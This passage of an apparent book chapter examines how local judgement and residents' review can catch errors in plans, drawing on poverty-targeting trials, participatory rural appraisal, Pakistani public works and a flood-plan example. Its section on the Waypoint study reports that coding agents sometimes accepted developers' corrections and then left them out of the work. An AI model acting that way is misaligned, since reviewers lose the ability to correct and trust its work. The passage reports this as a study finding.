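These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to consult people with something to gain, and J-PAL puts the cost for a lender at only about 40 rupees per loan. But the owners in Amravati did not know the payment formula. Surveyors told them only that people who reported what they believed would earn more. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change as people learned from experience how the formula worked. The owners also had less reason to lie than someone trying to keep a flood wall off their land, since they stood to gain only an extra ticket in a lottery for $100.

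### Finding the poorest households

Governments more often want to identify poor people than enterprising ones, and they commonly use one of two methods. In community targeting, residents choose who among them should receive a benefit. In a proxy means test, a formula estimates a household's poverty from facts a surveyor can verify, such as the number of rooms and the roof material.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared three ways of identifying poor households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh: ranking by residents, a proxy means test and a method based on mobile phone records. They measured poverty by surveying consumption per person in 5,006 households across 180 neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents met to rank households from poorest to richest, knowing that the poorest fifth would receive about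 $9 each. The proxy means test used 45 facts about each household, and the phone method used 1,578 statistics on activity such as calls, top-ups and movements between phone masts.

Aiken and colleagues fitted the two statistical methods on three-quarters of the households and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. They also asked households to privately rate themselves and eight others nearby, with no money at stake. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranked every household correctly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than random.

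| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Share of the poorest 21% that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 52% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 0.51 | 42% |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.40 | 30% |
| Neighbours' private ratings, confident ones only | 0.32 | 31% |
| Neighbours' private ratings, all | 0.23 | 28% |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 32% |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 26% |
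| Average wealth of the area | 0.09 | 24% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 21% |

The community meeting did only a little better than choosing households at random. It did no better when asked to find the poorest households within each neighbourhood, where residents should have the greatest advantage. It also cost more, at $2.33 per household compared with $1.25 for the proxy means test, although the test usually costs about $4 elsewhere.

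The best method used a formula to weigh 45 facts about each household. No ministry had these facts on file, so someone had to visit every household and ask specific questions. Phone records and area averages were the only sources a planner could consult from the office, and neither ranked households better than their neighbours did in private. The experiment therefore compares different ways of collecting local information.

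The study also offers a small test of whether better data matter more than better reasoning. Aiken and colleagues built the proxy means test from 45 household facts using four statistical methods, from ordinary regression to a "random forest" that combines many decision trees. The correlations all fell between 0.62 and 0.65, and the more elaborate methods did no better than ordinary regression. Replacing the phone records with the household facts, however, raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.65. A leading AI system, which is very different from these four methods, might get more out of the phone records.

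The worst result for local judgement came when Aiken and colleagues gave a program both the community's rankings and the 45 facts a surveyor could see. The program predicted consumption no better than it did with the facts alone. Private ratings did improve selection by a few percentage points when the planner otherwise had only phone records.

The comparison favoured the formula in some ways. The 45 facts came from the same survey as the consumption figures, in March 2023, while the community meetings took place in November. If a family's fortunes changed in those eight months, residents who took the change into account would have been scored as less accurate. In practice, governments also tend to collect such facts only every few years, and Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age. *How much do our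 neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2026) starts from the related idea that neighbours may notice a temporary setback that a list of possessions would miss. For example, a family that has just lost its only wage would still have the same roof.

### The dispute over the yardstick

The organisers in Cox's Bazar had asked residents to identify the households with the lowest "socio-economic status", not to rank them by consumption, and residents may take that status to include much besides how much a family eats and spends. Among households similar in consumption and other respects, residents at the meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose one headed by a widow or widower, whereas the proxy means test did not favour these households.

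*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010) compared community rankings with a proxy means test in 640 Indonesian villages. Measured by consumption, the test was again more accurate, though by a much smaller margin than in Bangladesh. Villagers were more likely than the test to choose people who considered themselves badly off, and they were more satisfied with the community ranking.

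*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) studied Indonesia's use of community targeting for larger sums and then across the whole country. Villages again directed help strongly towards households with low consumption, though slightly less strongly than an up-to-date proxy means test would have. They gave extra weight to widowhood, recent illness and the share of a family's spending that went on food.

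Residents' rankings may differ from a consumption survey because residents know about hardships the survey misses. A widow who lives on her savings may consume as much this month as the couple next door but be much closer to ruin. Residents may also care about different things, and think a widow deserves help even if she is no poorer. The rankings would look the same in either case, so they can't show whether residents are using local knowledge or expressing a local preference.

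Comparing local judgements with a measure other than consumption can help show whether the judgements are poor or consumption is a poor measure. Aiken and colleagues asked households whether they saw themselves as having more or less than others in the village. The private ratings by households and their neighbours matched these answers best, followed by the proxy means test. The community meetings did no better than the phone records. The private ratings therefore do much better on this measure than on consumption, but the meetings still do poorly. Either the meetings lost information that people gave when asked alone, or the participants were pursuing an aim that neither measure captures.

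Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* argues that technical models shape which approaches officials consider reasonable and displace other understandings of poverty. This is a fair objection to treating a formula as neutral, but it does not show that any particular village ranked its members well. If nobody says beforehand what would count as a mistake, no ranking by residents can count as wrong, and their judgement cannot help anyone find errors in a plan.

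Suppose the flood council has 40 places on a bus and ranks households by income, while residents rank them by who could not walk out alone. A researcher who scored both lists against income would find the residents' list inaccurate. The council should first decide whom the bus is for, and residents may have a right to a say in that decision regardless of how much they know. If the bus is for people who cannot walk out alone, the council can then compare both lists with how well people actually manage the walk.

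People's satisfaction with a list does not show that it is better. In Bangladesh, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one, but the phone method had hardly been explained to them. A later trial by Alatas and colleagues in 600 Indonesian villages also found that community targeting identified the poor less well but left recipients happier. A study in Niger that Aiken and colleagues cite found the reverse, with people more likely to see the proxy means test as legitimate.

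The Indonesian results also give less reason to worry about lying. The benefit in the high-stakes experiment was worth almost $1,000 over six years, yet Sumarto and colleagues found that villages performed about as well as in the original trial. In India, accuracy had fallen by about a third when only a few lottery tickets were at stake. One possible reason for the difference is group size, though neither experiment tested this. In a group of five, one person who favours a cousin can change the result, but in a whole village many people can favour their own relatives, and the effects may partly cancel out.

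### Supervisors who chose whom to monitor

Local people may also know how somebody will react to a change. In 2014 the government of Paraguay gave GPS phones to its agricultural advisers, who are supposed to visit farmers at home, so that supervisors could see where they went. For *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (2021), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues asked supervisors in the larger offices which half of their advisers should get phones if the aim was to increase effort. For their main comparison, the researchers ignored the answers and chose by lottery which offices received phones, so they could measure how a phone affected both the advisers whom supervisors had picked and the rest.

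Giving advisers phones raised the share of farmers who had received a visit in the past week from 27% to about 33%. The effect was about 15 percentage points larger for the advisers whom supervisors had picked. For the other advisers, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and the true effect could well be zero. Recorded traits such as age, distance from the farmers and personality scores explained little of the supervisors' choices, so the supervisors were apparently using knowledge that the ministry did not have.

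The value of the supervisors' knowledge depends on how many phones the ministry hands out. If every adviser gets one, the supervisors' choices make no difference. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the supervisors' advantage over a lottery is greatest when about half the advisers get a phone. When three-quarters do, the supervisors' choices raise visits by 7.7 percentage points across all advisers, compared with 4.8 for a lottery. Giving phones only to the advisers the supervisors choose can raise visits more than giving everyone a phone, because some advisers seem to work less when they are watched.

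Whether local judgement beats central data also depends on what the ministry does with its own records. Dal Bó and colleagues simulated three kinds of ministry. The first knew only how far each adviser had to travel, and it did better than assigning phones by lottery but never matched the supervisors. The second used advisers' traits to predict who was performing worst and gave them phones first. The third ran a pilot experiment to learn which traits went with a strong response to the phones. The second and third beat the supervisors at almost every scale of rollout, and the third raised visits by about 9 percentage points when 70% of the advisers got phones.

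The simulation probably overstates how well these last two would do. Dal Bó and colleagues worked out which traits mattered from a sample of 94 advisers and then tested the resulting rules on the same people. In a sample that small, some of the patterns will be due to chance and would not recur among new advisers. They say they ignored this error because they wanted to know whether a ministry could match the supervisors' advantage at all. A ministry that used its data well could probably close much of the gap, but the exact figure of 9 points is not very reliable.

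The supervisors were the advisers' bosses, and nobody asked the advisers for their opinion, although the phones affected them. All but one of the supervisors belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to choose fellow members for monitoring, which may have been favouritism. Their choices were still useful, so a judgement can be informative even if it is partly self-serving.

### Managers who overrule a computer

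A resident who reviews an AI system's plan is in much the same position as a manager who can change a computer's recommendation. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could alter the computer's figure. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Staff probably made large changes when they knew something definite, such as that a big customer had cancelled, and small ones when they had no such information. Changes that raised a forecast helped much less often than changes that lowered it, which suggests wishful thinking.

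Hiring managers did worse in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test increased new workers' time in the job by about 15%. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations got workers who left sooner. Unlike the test's designers, these managers had met the applicants, but they could learn much less from a short interview than neighbours in Amravati had learned from watching each other work for months.

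Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car parts retailer where staff could override a program that recommended what to stock. The overrides reduced profits overall but increased them for products whose sales were still growing. One would expect the staff's knowledge to help most with new products, because a program that learns from past sales has little data on them.

Discretion can also help when people use it to decide where to look. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a study of factory inspections in India, in which extra inspections of randomly chosen plants did little to reduce pollution compared with a smaller number of inspections at plants the inspectors chose.

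The programs in these studies were simple by current standards. A much better program would make some of the staff's corrections unnecessary, especially those an analyst could have worked out from the sales records, but someone would still have to tell it about the cancelled order.

### Questions that suit local judgement

People in Amravati were not unusually well informed about their neighbours' wealth. When peers ranked an owner one percentile higher for household assets, the owner's actual rank was only about a fifth of a percentile higher on average. The link between neighbours' ratings and consumption in Bangladesh was roughly as weak, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Yet peers' ratings in India added information beyond the recorded traits, while community rankings added nothing to the household facts in Bangladesh.

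The most likely explanation is that the two groups were answering different questions. A surveyor can record visible signs of poverty, such as the roof, rooms and family size, in 15 minutes. The surveyor can't tell from these whether a tailor would spend $100 on cloth or on a wedding, but her neighbours have seen how she handles money. Local judgement seems to work best for predicting how particular people will respond to a change, as with the traders' grants and the advisers' phones. A planner can narrow the gap by running a trial first, but this isn't possible for many plans, such as those that depend on who would leave a district if it flooded repeatedly.

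Local judgement does worst when people are asked for an overall verdict on something an outsider could measure, but even then the results depend on how the question is asked. In Bangladesh, neighbours did much better when they rated each household separately than when they ranked the same households, and the ratings they were confident in were better still. In India, comparing each owner with the wider community also worked slightly better than ranking group members against each other. A council that wants to know who needs help in a flood should therefore ask residents whether a particular neighbour can manage stairs, and how sure they are, rather than ask them to rank the street by vulnerability.

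Unlike in the mill gate case, researchers in these experiments recorded each person's knowledge as a rating and discarded the reasons, because ratings are easy to compare with outcomes. A neighbour in Cox's Bazar who placed a family near the bottom may have known that the father had just lost his boat. An official could have checked that in an afternoon, but the form had no space for reasons.

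## How affected people are brought to check a plan

The forty households on the mill side know about the locked gate, but they can object to their planned evacuation route only if they notice that it runs into that gate. The argument's third premise is that people can notice such conflicts by looking at the plan. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, because researchers have mainly tested how well residents describe their own circumstances, not how well they spot faults in a proposal.

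### Asking first or showing a draft

Planners could ask people what they know before drawing up a plan, but they can only ask about things they already suspect. Robert Chambers (1994), in *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)*, describes how this went wrong in the Eastern Visayas in the Philippines, where agricultural researchers gave farmers a highly structured questionnaire based on what the research staff thought was important. The answers pointed to declining soil fertility as the farmers' most pressing problem. The researchers worked on that for two years, but the farmers did not adopt their solutions. Open-ended conversations later showed that the worst problem was a weed called cogon, which kept land out of use for long periods.

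Open questions were enough in that case because every farmer was thinking about the weed. Few people think about the mill gate, so a resident may not mention it until she sees a route that crosses the footbridge.

Showing people a draft plan draws out more of what they know if the planner has written down the plan's assumptions. In memory experiments, people generally recognise far more than they can recall without a prompt, which seems to favour showing a draft, but they are recognising words they have already been shown. A resident who reads "cross the footbridge behind the mill" has to remember the gate herself, because the draft doesn't mention it. The mention of the footbridge helps, though usually less than seeing the thing to be remembered. If the draft also says "we assume that the footbridge is open all night", she only has to decide whether that is true.

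Chambers reports a case in which two village officials saw no need to check their records until they had something concrete to compare them with. In August 1993, about twenty villagers in San Mauricio, in the Philippines, began mapping their village of just over sixty households, including details of the people, their education and their land. The village captain and secretary said this was unnecessary because they already had census figures. As the map took shape, they noticed discrepancies, corrected what they found to be errors in their own records, and ended up taking all their census data from the map. This is a single story that Chambers heard from someone else, and the officials were learning from their neighbours as well as from the map.

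A draft also has drawbacks. People tend to look at what it contains and may not notice what it leaves out. Residents in Brooklyn noticed that the government's standard urban diet left out the river fish many of them ate, but a diet is a short list of familiar things. Drains missing from a flood model would be harder to notice. A draft also comes late. Once the council has surveyed the line of the wall and priced the pumps, a resident who asks why there has to be a wall is asking it to discard months of work. Planners should therefore ask people what they want before drafting, and use the draft to bring out facts that nobody thought to mention.

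### Maps, walks, calendars and rankings

Participatory appraisal is a family of methods in which residents map, rank and analyse their own circumstances for use in planning. In *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (1994), Chambers traces it partly to frustration with long questionnaires, which tended to produce late, unreliable reports that nobody used. It was also a reaction to what he calls rural development tourism, short visits to the countryside by professionals from the city. These visitors stayed close to towns and main roads and came in the dry season, when life was often easier. They met more men than women and more elites than poor people, and were too polite to ask to see the worst conditions. A planner that relies on records of such visits will have the same gaps in its data, however well it reasons.

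The first response, in the late 1970s, was rapid rural appraisal. Outsiders used quicker, less formal methods but still took the information away to analyse it. In participatory appraisal, which spread from the late 1980s, residents do the analysis and keep the results. The outsiders get them started and then try not to interfere. Four of the methods would be particularly useful in the flood district.

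Residents draw a map of their village on the ground or on paper, using chalk, sticks, seeds or whatever is to hand. One map may show the houses and who lives in them, and another the fields, water and trees. In parts of southern India, villagers placed a card on the map for each household, marked with symbols for the numbers of men, women and children, their possessions, and whether anyone was disabled. Everyone present can see the map and point to it, so people correct each other as they go, and nobody needs to be able to read. In the flood district, a map like this would show which houses contain people who need help, whereas the census gives only a total for the area.

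On a **walk across the area**, residents lead outsiders along a route, often from high ground to low, and discuss the soils, crops, water and problems they pass. The people who drew the map often act as guides, so the walk also tests the map. People can also show things on a walk that they have trouble explaining indoors, such as the boatman's sense that a landing place is bad. The time of day matters, because a group that followed the evacuation route at noon would find the mill gate open and could miss that it is shut at other times.

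**Seasonal calendars** show when in the year things happen. Residents lay out twelve stones for the months, then put seeds beside each one for the number of rainy days and broken sticks for the amount of rain. They can use the same row of stones for farm work, illness, debt, food supplies and people leaving to find jobs. In Galkada, a village in Sri Lanka, women improved on the method by spacing the seeds to show how the rainy days fell within each month. A calendar for the flood district might show that half the volunteer wardens are away picking fruit in the month when floods are most likely.

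In **wealth ranking**, residents sort cards, one for each household, into piles from best off to worst off, either privately or in a group. Their reasons can be as useful as the piles, because residents mention things a visitor would not see, such as debts and insecure jobs. The council could have residents sort the same cards by which households could leave home without help.

Chambers recommends using such methods in sequence. A map gives a list of households, the list provides the cards for ranking, and the ranking identifies groups of people who may want different things. Residents or outsiders then present the findings so that everyone can check and correct them. This last step is the closest to reviewing a plan, but a plan describes something that has not happened yet, whereas here people can compare the findings with the village they see every day.

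### How accurate the results are

Chambers distinguishes reliability (getting the same answer each time) from validity (getting close to the truth). His evidence is strongest for simple counts. In the village of Ramasamypatti in Tamil Nadu, four groups of villagers independently worked out the population by different methods, and all got 355. In Maharashtra, India's National Council for Applied Economic Research compared an ordinary sample survey of 120 villages with participatory methods in ten carefully chosen ones. The population figures from the participatory maps were much closer to the recent national census than the survey's were.

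The evidence on wealth ranking is less clear. In 1992, a department of the Christian Medical College in Vellore, southern India, had five very experienced investigators survey 412 households and classify them by housing, occupation, possessions and income. Groups of local men and women classified the same households by ranking them. The two methods agreed on 62% of the households. Senior researchers then visited and closely examined about half of the households on which the methods disagreed, and decided that the villagers were right in 92% of those cases, or roughly 72 of 78.

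The villagers in Vellore did far better than those in Bangladesh, where community meetings identified the poorest households little better than chance. Part of the difference may come from how researchers checked the results. In Bangladesh they compared the rankings with a survey of consumption, while in Vellore they visited homes and made a judgement, probably taking into account the debts and job prospects that the villagers had considered. Chambers doesn't mention whether the Vellore researchers knew which classification was the villagers' when they judged. They also checked only the households on which the two methods disagreed, so they would have missed any that both got wrong.

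Chambers also cites twelve exercises in which informants who ranked the same village separately agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.77. This shows that the rankings are reliable, but neighbours can agree because they share a mistaken belief, as many of the Cumbrian farmers did about Sellafield.

The rainfall studies raise a different problem, which is that anyone who looks for an explanation only when farmers appear to be wrong will rarely find that they are. In May 1990, farmers near Lumle in Nepal took 45 minutes to lay out the rainfall in a normal year and a second pattern that they said came one year in five. A researcher, Gill, compared this with twenty years of daily records from a nearby weather station. At first the farmers seemed to be wrong in places, but after closer study Gill concluded that in those respects their account was better than the station's averages. Gill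 may well be right, since an average can hide a pattern that comes every fifth year. In Kenya, when farmers' accounts in six areas differed from one another and from a nearby station, the researchers attributed this to real local differences in rainfall, although they did not rule out mistakes by the farmers.

Chambers advocates these methods, and many of his examples come from people who used them, but he also includes a failure. A researcher in northern Zambia interviewed thirty farmers in a week, called it a rapid appraisal, and concluded that growing maize had made their food supply more secure. The anthropologist Johan Pottier argued that the conclusion was wrong and that the hurried interviews had taken no account of who was speaking or why. People may tell a visitor what seems polite or prudent, so an interviewer can get the same false answer from everyone.

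Chambers thinks that people's rankings agree when they all know the relevant information, share the same criteria, care about the subject and see no advantage in misleading anyone. The subject of the mill gate meets all four conditions for most people who live near it, though not for the owner, while the subject of a neighbour's failing heart may meet none of them.

### Who speaks in a public session

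The anthropologist David Mosse criticised participatory appraisal because its public sessions tend to record what powerful people say. If everybody can see a map, including the landlord, a tenant may not want to mark the shed where he houses his cousins. A woman may not want to contradict her father-in-law about which path is safe. If nobody corrects the map, an outsider may assume that everyone agrees with it.

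Chambers accepts that in a group, "one person may dominate and overrule others". Working in separate groups reveals some of the views that would be overruled. In a study in Bangladesh, groups of men and groups of women ranked households very similarly by wealth, but their classifications by health matched in only about 40% of cases. If they had all met together, they would have produced one list that hid this disagreement. For a flood plan, health matters more than wealth because it determines who can walk to the school.

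MYRADA, an Indian organisation, has separate groups rank the households before meeting to settle their differences. This keeps the main benefit of a public session, that people can correct honest mistakes, and makes it harder for one person to set the answer from the start. The flood council could likewise collect comments privately before holding a meeting. The next section covers people who lie on purpose.

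Participation can also be a formality. In *Paradigm Shifts and the Practice of Participatory Research and Development* (1994), Chambers distinguishes three uses of the word: a cosmetic label that makes a project look good, a way to get local people to contribute labour and resources, and a process that lets them take charge. A council that shows residents its plan after signing the building contracts is using participation as a label. It might still learn about the gate, because residents can correct a fact whatever the council's motives are, but it has less reason to act on the correction.

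### Whether taking part improves a project

If residents catch serious errors, projects they take part in should turn out better. Khwaja tested this in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?* (2009), which studied 132 small public works, including irrigation channels, flood defences, roads and small hydroelectric plants, in 99 communities in Baltistan, a mountainous region of northern Pakistan. A government department or a charity had paid for most of the projects, and the community was then responsible for upkeep. Engineers and surveyors scored each project's condition from 0 to about 100. Khwaja also asked five randomly chosen households in each community whether they had taken part in each of twenty decisions about the project.

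Communities that take part more may also be better run in other ways, so Khwaja focused on communities with two projects and compared one with the other. A project scored about 5.5 points better when participation in non-technical decisions was 10 percentage points higher, and 3.8 points worse when participation in technical decisions was higher by the same amount. Both figures are imprecise because this comparison included only 64 projects. The benefit could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 11 points, and the harm from almost nothing to 7.5. Across all 132 projects, without the comparison inside communities, the figures were smaller, at 3.0 points better and 1.8 worse.

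The non-technical decisions included which project to build, how to share its benefits, who would contribute labour and how to punish misuse. The technical ones were the site, scale, design, timetable and raising money from outside. The site fits awkwardly among these, since residents probably know a lot about where a channel will silt up or a slope will slide. Khwaja found similar results for individual decisions in an earlier study, but these figures alone do not show that residents have nothing useful to contribute about sites.

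That earlier study, *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?* (Khwaja, 2004), offers an explanation of how participation can do harm. Taking part in a decision lets people exchange information, but it also gives them more influence and the outside agency less. Engineers with less control over a design have less reason to put effort into it, and the community cannot easily replace their skill. On this account, the harm comes from the shift in control and not from what the residents said. Residents could therefore tell the engineers about a gate or a landslide without doing any damage, as long as the engineers remained responsible for the design. Khwaja did not measure information and influence separately, so this remains a prediction.

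The benefit may not come from local knowledge either. Khwaja measured how well people maintained their projects, and people may look after a channel better because they chose it, even if they corrected nothing in the plan. Participation also seemed to matter less where land was unequally divided. A 10-point increase in participation in non-technical decisions raised the score by about 1 point in these communities and 7 points in more equal ones, although a difference that size could be due to chance. Khwaja suggests that participation in unequal communities is less representative, which fits Mosse's criticism.

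*Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao 2013) reviews more than 400 papers and books on local participatory development, to which the World Bank had allocated almost $85 billion over the previous decade. Mansuri and Rao write that such development was arguably still driven "more by ideology and optimism than by systematic analysis". They distinguish organic participation, which civic groups organise for themselves, from induced participation, which governments and donors try to create through projects. When residents review a plan, their participation would usually be induced, because the planner invites them. Mansuri and Rao think induced participation requires a long-term commitment, attention to local circumstances and honest monitoring that allows people to learn from failure.

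In their summary of the report, Mansuri and Rao add that most of the Bank's own participatory projects, though meant to draw on local knowledge, paid too little attention to local context and lacked monitoring from which anyone could learn. Inviting people to take part evidently does not ensure that what they know reaches the design. Mansuri and Rao think participation works best when citizens exert pressure and an effective central state supports them. For the flood plan, someone at the council therefore needs the time and authority to move a route.

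*Localizing Development* also cites a study of projects in Pakistan, in which communities with above-average schooling maintained their projects far better. Schooling may go with many other advantages, but the finding is a reason to be careful about how a planner presents its proposals. If only well-educated residents can follow the plan, they will check the parts that cover their own streets, and errors elsewhere will remain.

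### Reviewing plans written by AI

Software developers already review plans written by AI every day. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, can first produce a plan for a developer to approve. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who work this way. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line. Residents of the flood district cannot rely on correcting a plan later, because the council cannot easily undo a wall and nobody can inspect an evacuation before it happens.

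Some of the plans did not account for facts that the agent had not found. One developer described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another had come across constraints that existed only "in someone's head". A more thorough agent might have found the wiki page, but it would have had to ask someone about the other constraints.

Felder and colleagues concluded that plans should show their assumptions, the evidence for them and the limits of what the agent looked at. They built a system called Waypoint that makes agents write plans this way. Each plan lists what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. Each important assumption has a label showing whether the agent found evidence for it in the code, took it from a named outside source, plans to test it later, or is merely asserting it. If nothing supports an assumption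 and no test is planned, the agent must state what will happen if the assumption is false. Waypoint folds away the technical detail, and developers can comment on any line or reject an assumption.

In a trial, sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents. They made 54 comments and requests without Waypoint and 83 with it. Requests for tests or evidence rose from 6 to 20, and corrections or additions to what the software should do rose from 7 to 15. Requests about how the plan was laid out fell from 12 to 7. The developers felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint, but the average time to review and revise a plan rose from 8 minutes to 18.

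Better presentation therefore seems to direct people's attention to the substance of a plan. It is less certain that it helps them find errors. Every program the agents built from these plans passed all the tests of what the task required, as did the programs they built without a plan, so the trial had little chance of showing that a review had prevented a failure. Waypoint also changed how agents wrote and carried out plans, and Felder and colleagues cannot tell which of its features made the difference. None of the developers had seen the software before, so they lacked local knowledge, like visitors to the district. People who know the place might gain more from a list of assumptions, because they would know which ones are false.

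Developers who used Waypoint were more willing to let the agent go ahead, but they did no better on a short quiz about the software and the plan. A clear layout can make people more confident in a plan without helping them understand it. Felder and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible. A council should pay attention to the particular lines residents have confirmed or rejected, and not take their approval of an attractive plan as evidence that it is sound.

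Agents also sometimes accepted corrections and then ignored them. Felder and colleagues looked at the developers' requests that had made it into the final plans and whose outcome could be checked. Agents carried out 11 of 18 in the ordinary planning mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. The council might similarly agree to move the route off the footbridge but leave the old route on the wardens' maps.

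### What a household would need to see

Suppose the full flood plan is 150 pages long. At two minutes a page, a resident would need five hours to read it, and hardly anybody would finish. One reader from each of the district's 200 households would need 1,000 hours in total. An AI planner can instead write a separate page for each household, at almost no cost, with only the steps that household has to take. If each page takes ten minutes to check, the whole district needs about 33 hours.

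Borrowing from Waypoint, the page for one invented household on the mill side might look like this:

| What you would do | What we are assuming | Why we think so | If we are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave when the siren sounds | You can hear it indoors at night | We have not tested this | You leave too late |
| Cross the footbridge behind the mill | You can get onto it at any hour | It is on the map, but nobody has visited at night | You reach a dead end and have to turn back |
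| Climb the 22 steps to the school | Everyone in your home can manage them | The last census listed no disability here | Somebody has to be carried |
| Arrive within 25 minutes | You leave together and go straight there | We used a standard walking speed | You may reach the bridge when it is most crowded |

The page uses residents' own names for places, such as "the footbridge behind the mill" instead of "node 41". The second column matters most. A resident who read only the instruction to cross the footbridge might picture it in daylight, but the words "at any hour" should make her think of the gate. She can answer "true", "false" or "not sure" on each line, with space for a reason that an official can check. Asking whether she supports the plan would be much less useful, because she could answer without thinking about the bridge.

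Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, so that people don't get into the habit of clicking "yes". Treating silence as acceptance would be a mistake with households, because many of them will never open the envelope. The council should count a line as checked only if somebody has answered it.

A low response rate matters much more for facts that few households know. Suppose 30% of households return the page, and half of those notice a problem they know about. Each household then has a 15% chance of reporting a given fact it knows. Forty households know about the gate, so the chance that none of them reports it is 0.85 to the power of 40, or about 0.15%. If only one household knows that the grandmother in the back room cannot climb steps, the council has an 85% chance of missing her. Somebody will have to knock on doors to find out about people like her.

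The calculation for the gate assumes that households make their mistakes independently. If the page called the bridge "node 41", all forty households might miss the problem for the same reason, and sending out more copies would not help. The council should therefore try the page on a few residents first and ask each to describe the route aloud.

Separate pages can also hide problems that involve the whole district, as they might have done with the water temples in Bali, so the council should lay out a large map of all the routes in a public hall, where people can trace them and notice that three streets converge on the same corner. It should also walk each route with residents after dark. A notice on the footbridge explaining that forty households would cross there at night would reach the postman and anyone else who knows the gate but lives outside the district.

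When the pages come back, each household should get a reply to every objection, giving either the plan's new wording or the reason for not changing it. The council should then check the wardens' maps against those replies.

The council could also measure how often people notice errors. It could put an old evacuation plan in the new format and change one fact on each of twenty households' pages, such as which side of the road a path starts on. If twelve households spotted the change, the estimated rate would be 60%, give or take about 20 percentage points. The result would apply only to similar errors, and a path on the wrong side of the road is easier to notice than a mistake about whether a gate is open all day.

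## Telling sound objections from mistaken and self-interested ones

When the households of the flood district return their pages, the council has to decide which objections to believe. One resident may have confused two drains, and another may have invented a problem to keep the wall away from her garden. The council may miss a real problem, such as the mill gate, if it dismisses too many objections, but it will spoil a mostly sound plan if it accepts too many.

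### How many false alarms 200 households raise

Suppose a flaw in the plan affects five of the 200 households, and each has a 0.6 chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the council hears about it about 99% of the time.

Suppose also that each household has a 2% chance of objecting to something that is fine. The council then gets an average of four false alarms per plan, and even a perfect plan draws at least one objection 98% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). A council that dropped every plan that anybody objected to would drop nearly all of them.

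False alarms do much less damage if each objection must name a fact that an official can check. Suppose the check upholds 95% of true objections and 5% of false ones. Each of the five affected households then has a 0.57 chance (0.6 × 0.95) of having its objection upheld, and each household has a 0.001 chance (0.02 × 0.05) of having a false alarm upheld.

| | Flaw that touches five households | Sound plan |
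|---|---|---|
| At least one household objects | 99% | 98% |
| At least one objection survives the check | 98.5% | 18% |

Whether the council should accept an 18% chance of stopping a sound plan depends on how often plans are flawed. In the earlier footbridge example, a sound plan gained 1 unit, a flawed one lost 2 and a dropped one gained nothing. With those values, review with a check gives a better average result than no review if more than about 8% of plans are flawed. It raises the average from 0.10 to 0.57 when 30% are flawed, but lowers it from 0.85 to 0.78 when 5% are.

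But the council rarely has to drop a whole plan. If it upholds a false alarm and only has to move one route that was already fine, it avoids most of that loss. Checking four false alarms at an hour each takes half a day.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

These figures hold if households make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one time in five, the page describes a step so badly that nobody notices the flaw, and that the rest of the time each of the five households independently has a 75% chance of noticing it. Each household still notices the flaw 60% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one reports it falls from 99% to 80%.

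People can also share a false alarm. If forty households hear a rumour that the new pumping station will push sewage into their cellars, the council gets forty objections making the same claim. An official who judged each letter separately, with a 5% chance of wrongly upholding each one, would have an 87% chance of upholding at least one. Checking the claim once keeps the risk at 5%. The council should therefore group objections by the claim they make. The number of people behind a claim matters only if they observed the problem independently, as when five households have each seen water come up through their own drain.

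The checks can also fail together. An official who visits the footbridge only by day will reject all forty true objections at once.

### Advice from people with a stake

Some false objections are deliberate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it.

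Suppose a street's warden knows how many sandbags the street needs, and the council knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The council wants to send exactly the number needed, while the warden would like ten more. If the council believed any figure the warden gave, the warden would add ten. The council would expect this and subtract ten, which would give the warden a reason to add more, so the council can't rely on the warden to report the exact number honestly.

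The council can trust vaguer answers. Suppose the warden says only "few" for a need below 30 and "many" for a need above it, and the council sends the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65 bags. A warden whose street needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. With a smaller need the warden prefers 15, and with a larger one 65, so the warden never gains by lying.

Crawford and Sobel prove that advice in their model always takes this form, in which the adviser in effect reveals only a range. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out the ranges for a case like the sandbags, where each side's loss is the square of the distance from the number it wants. If b is the adviser's bias and the θs are the boundaries between ranges, then

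θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b,

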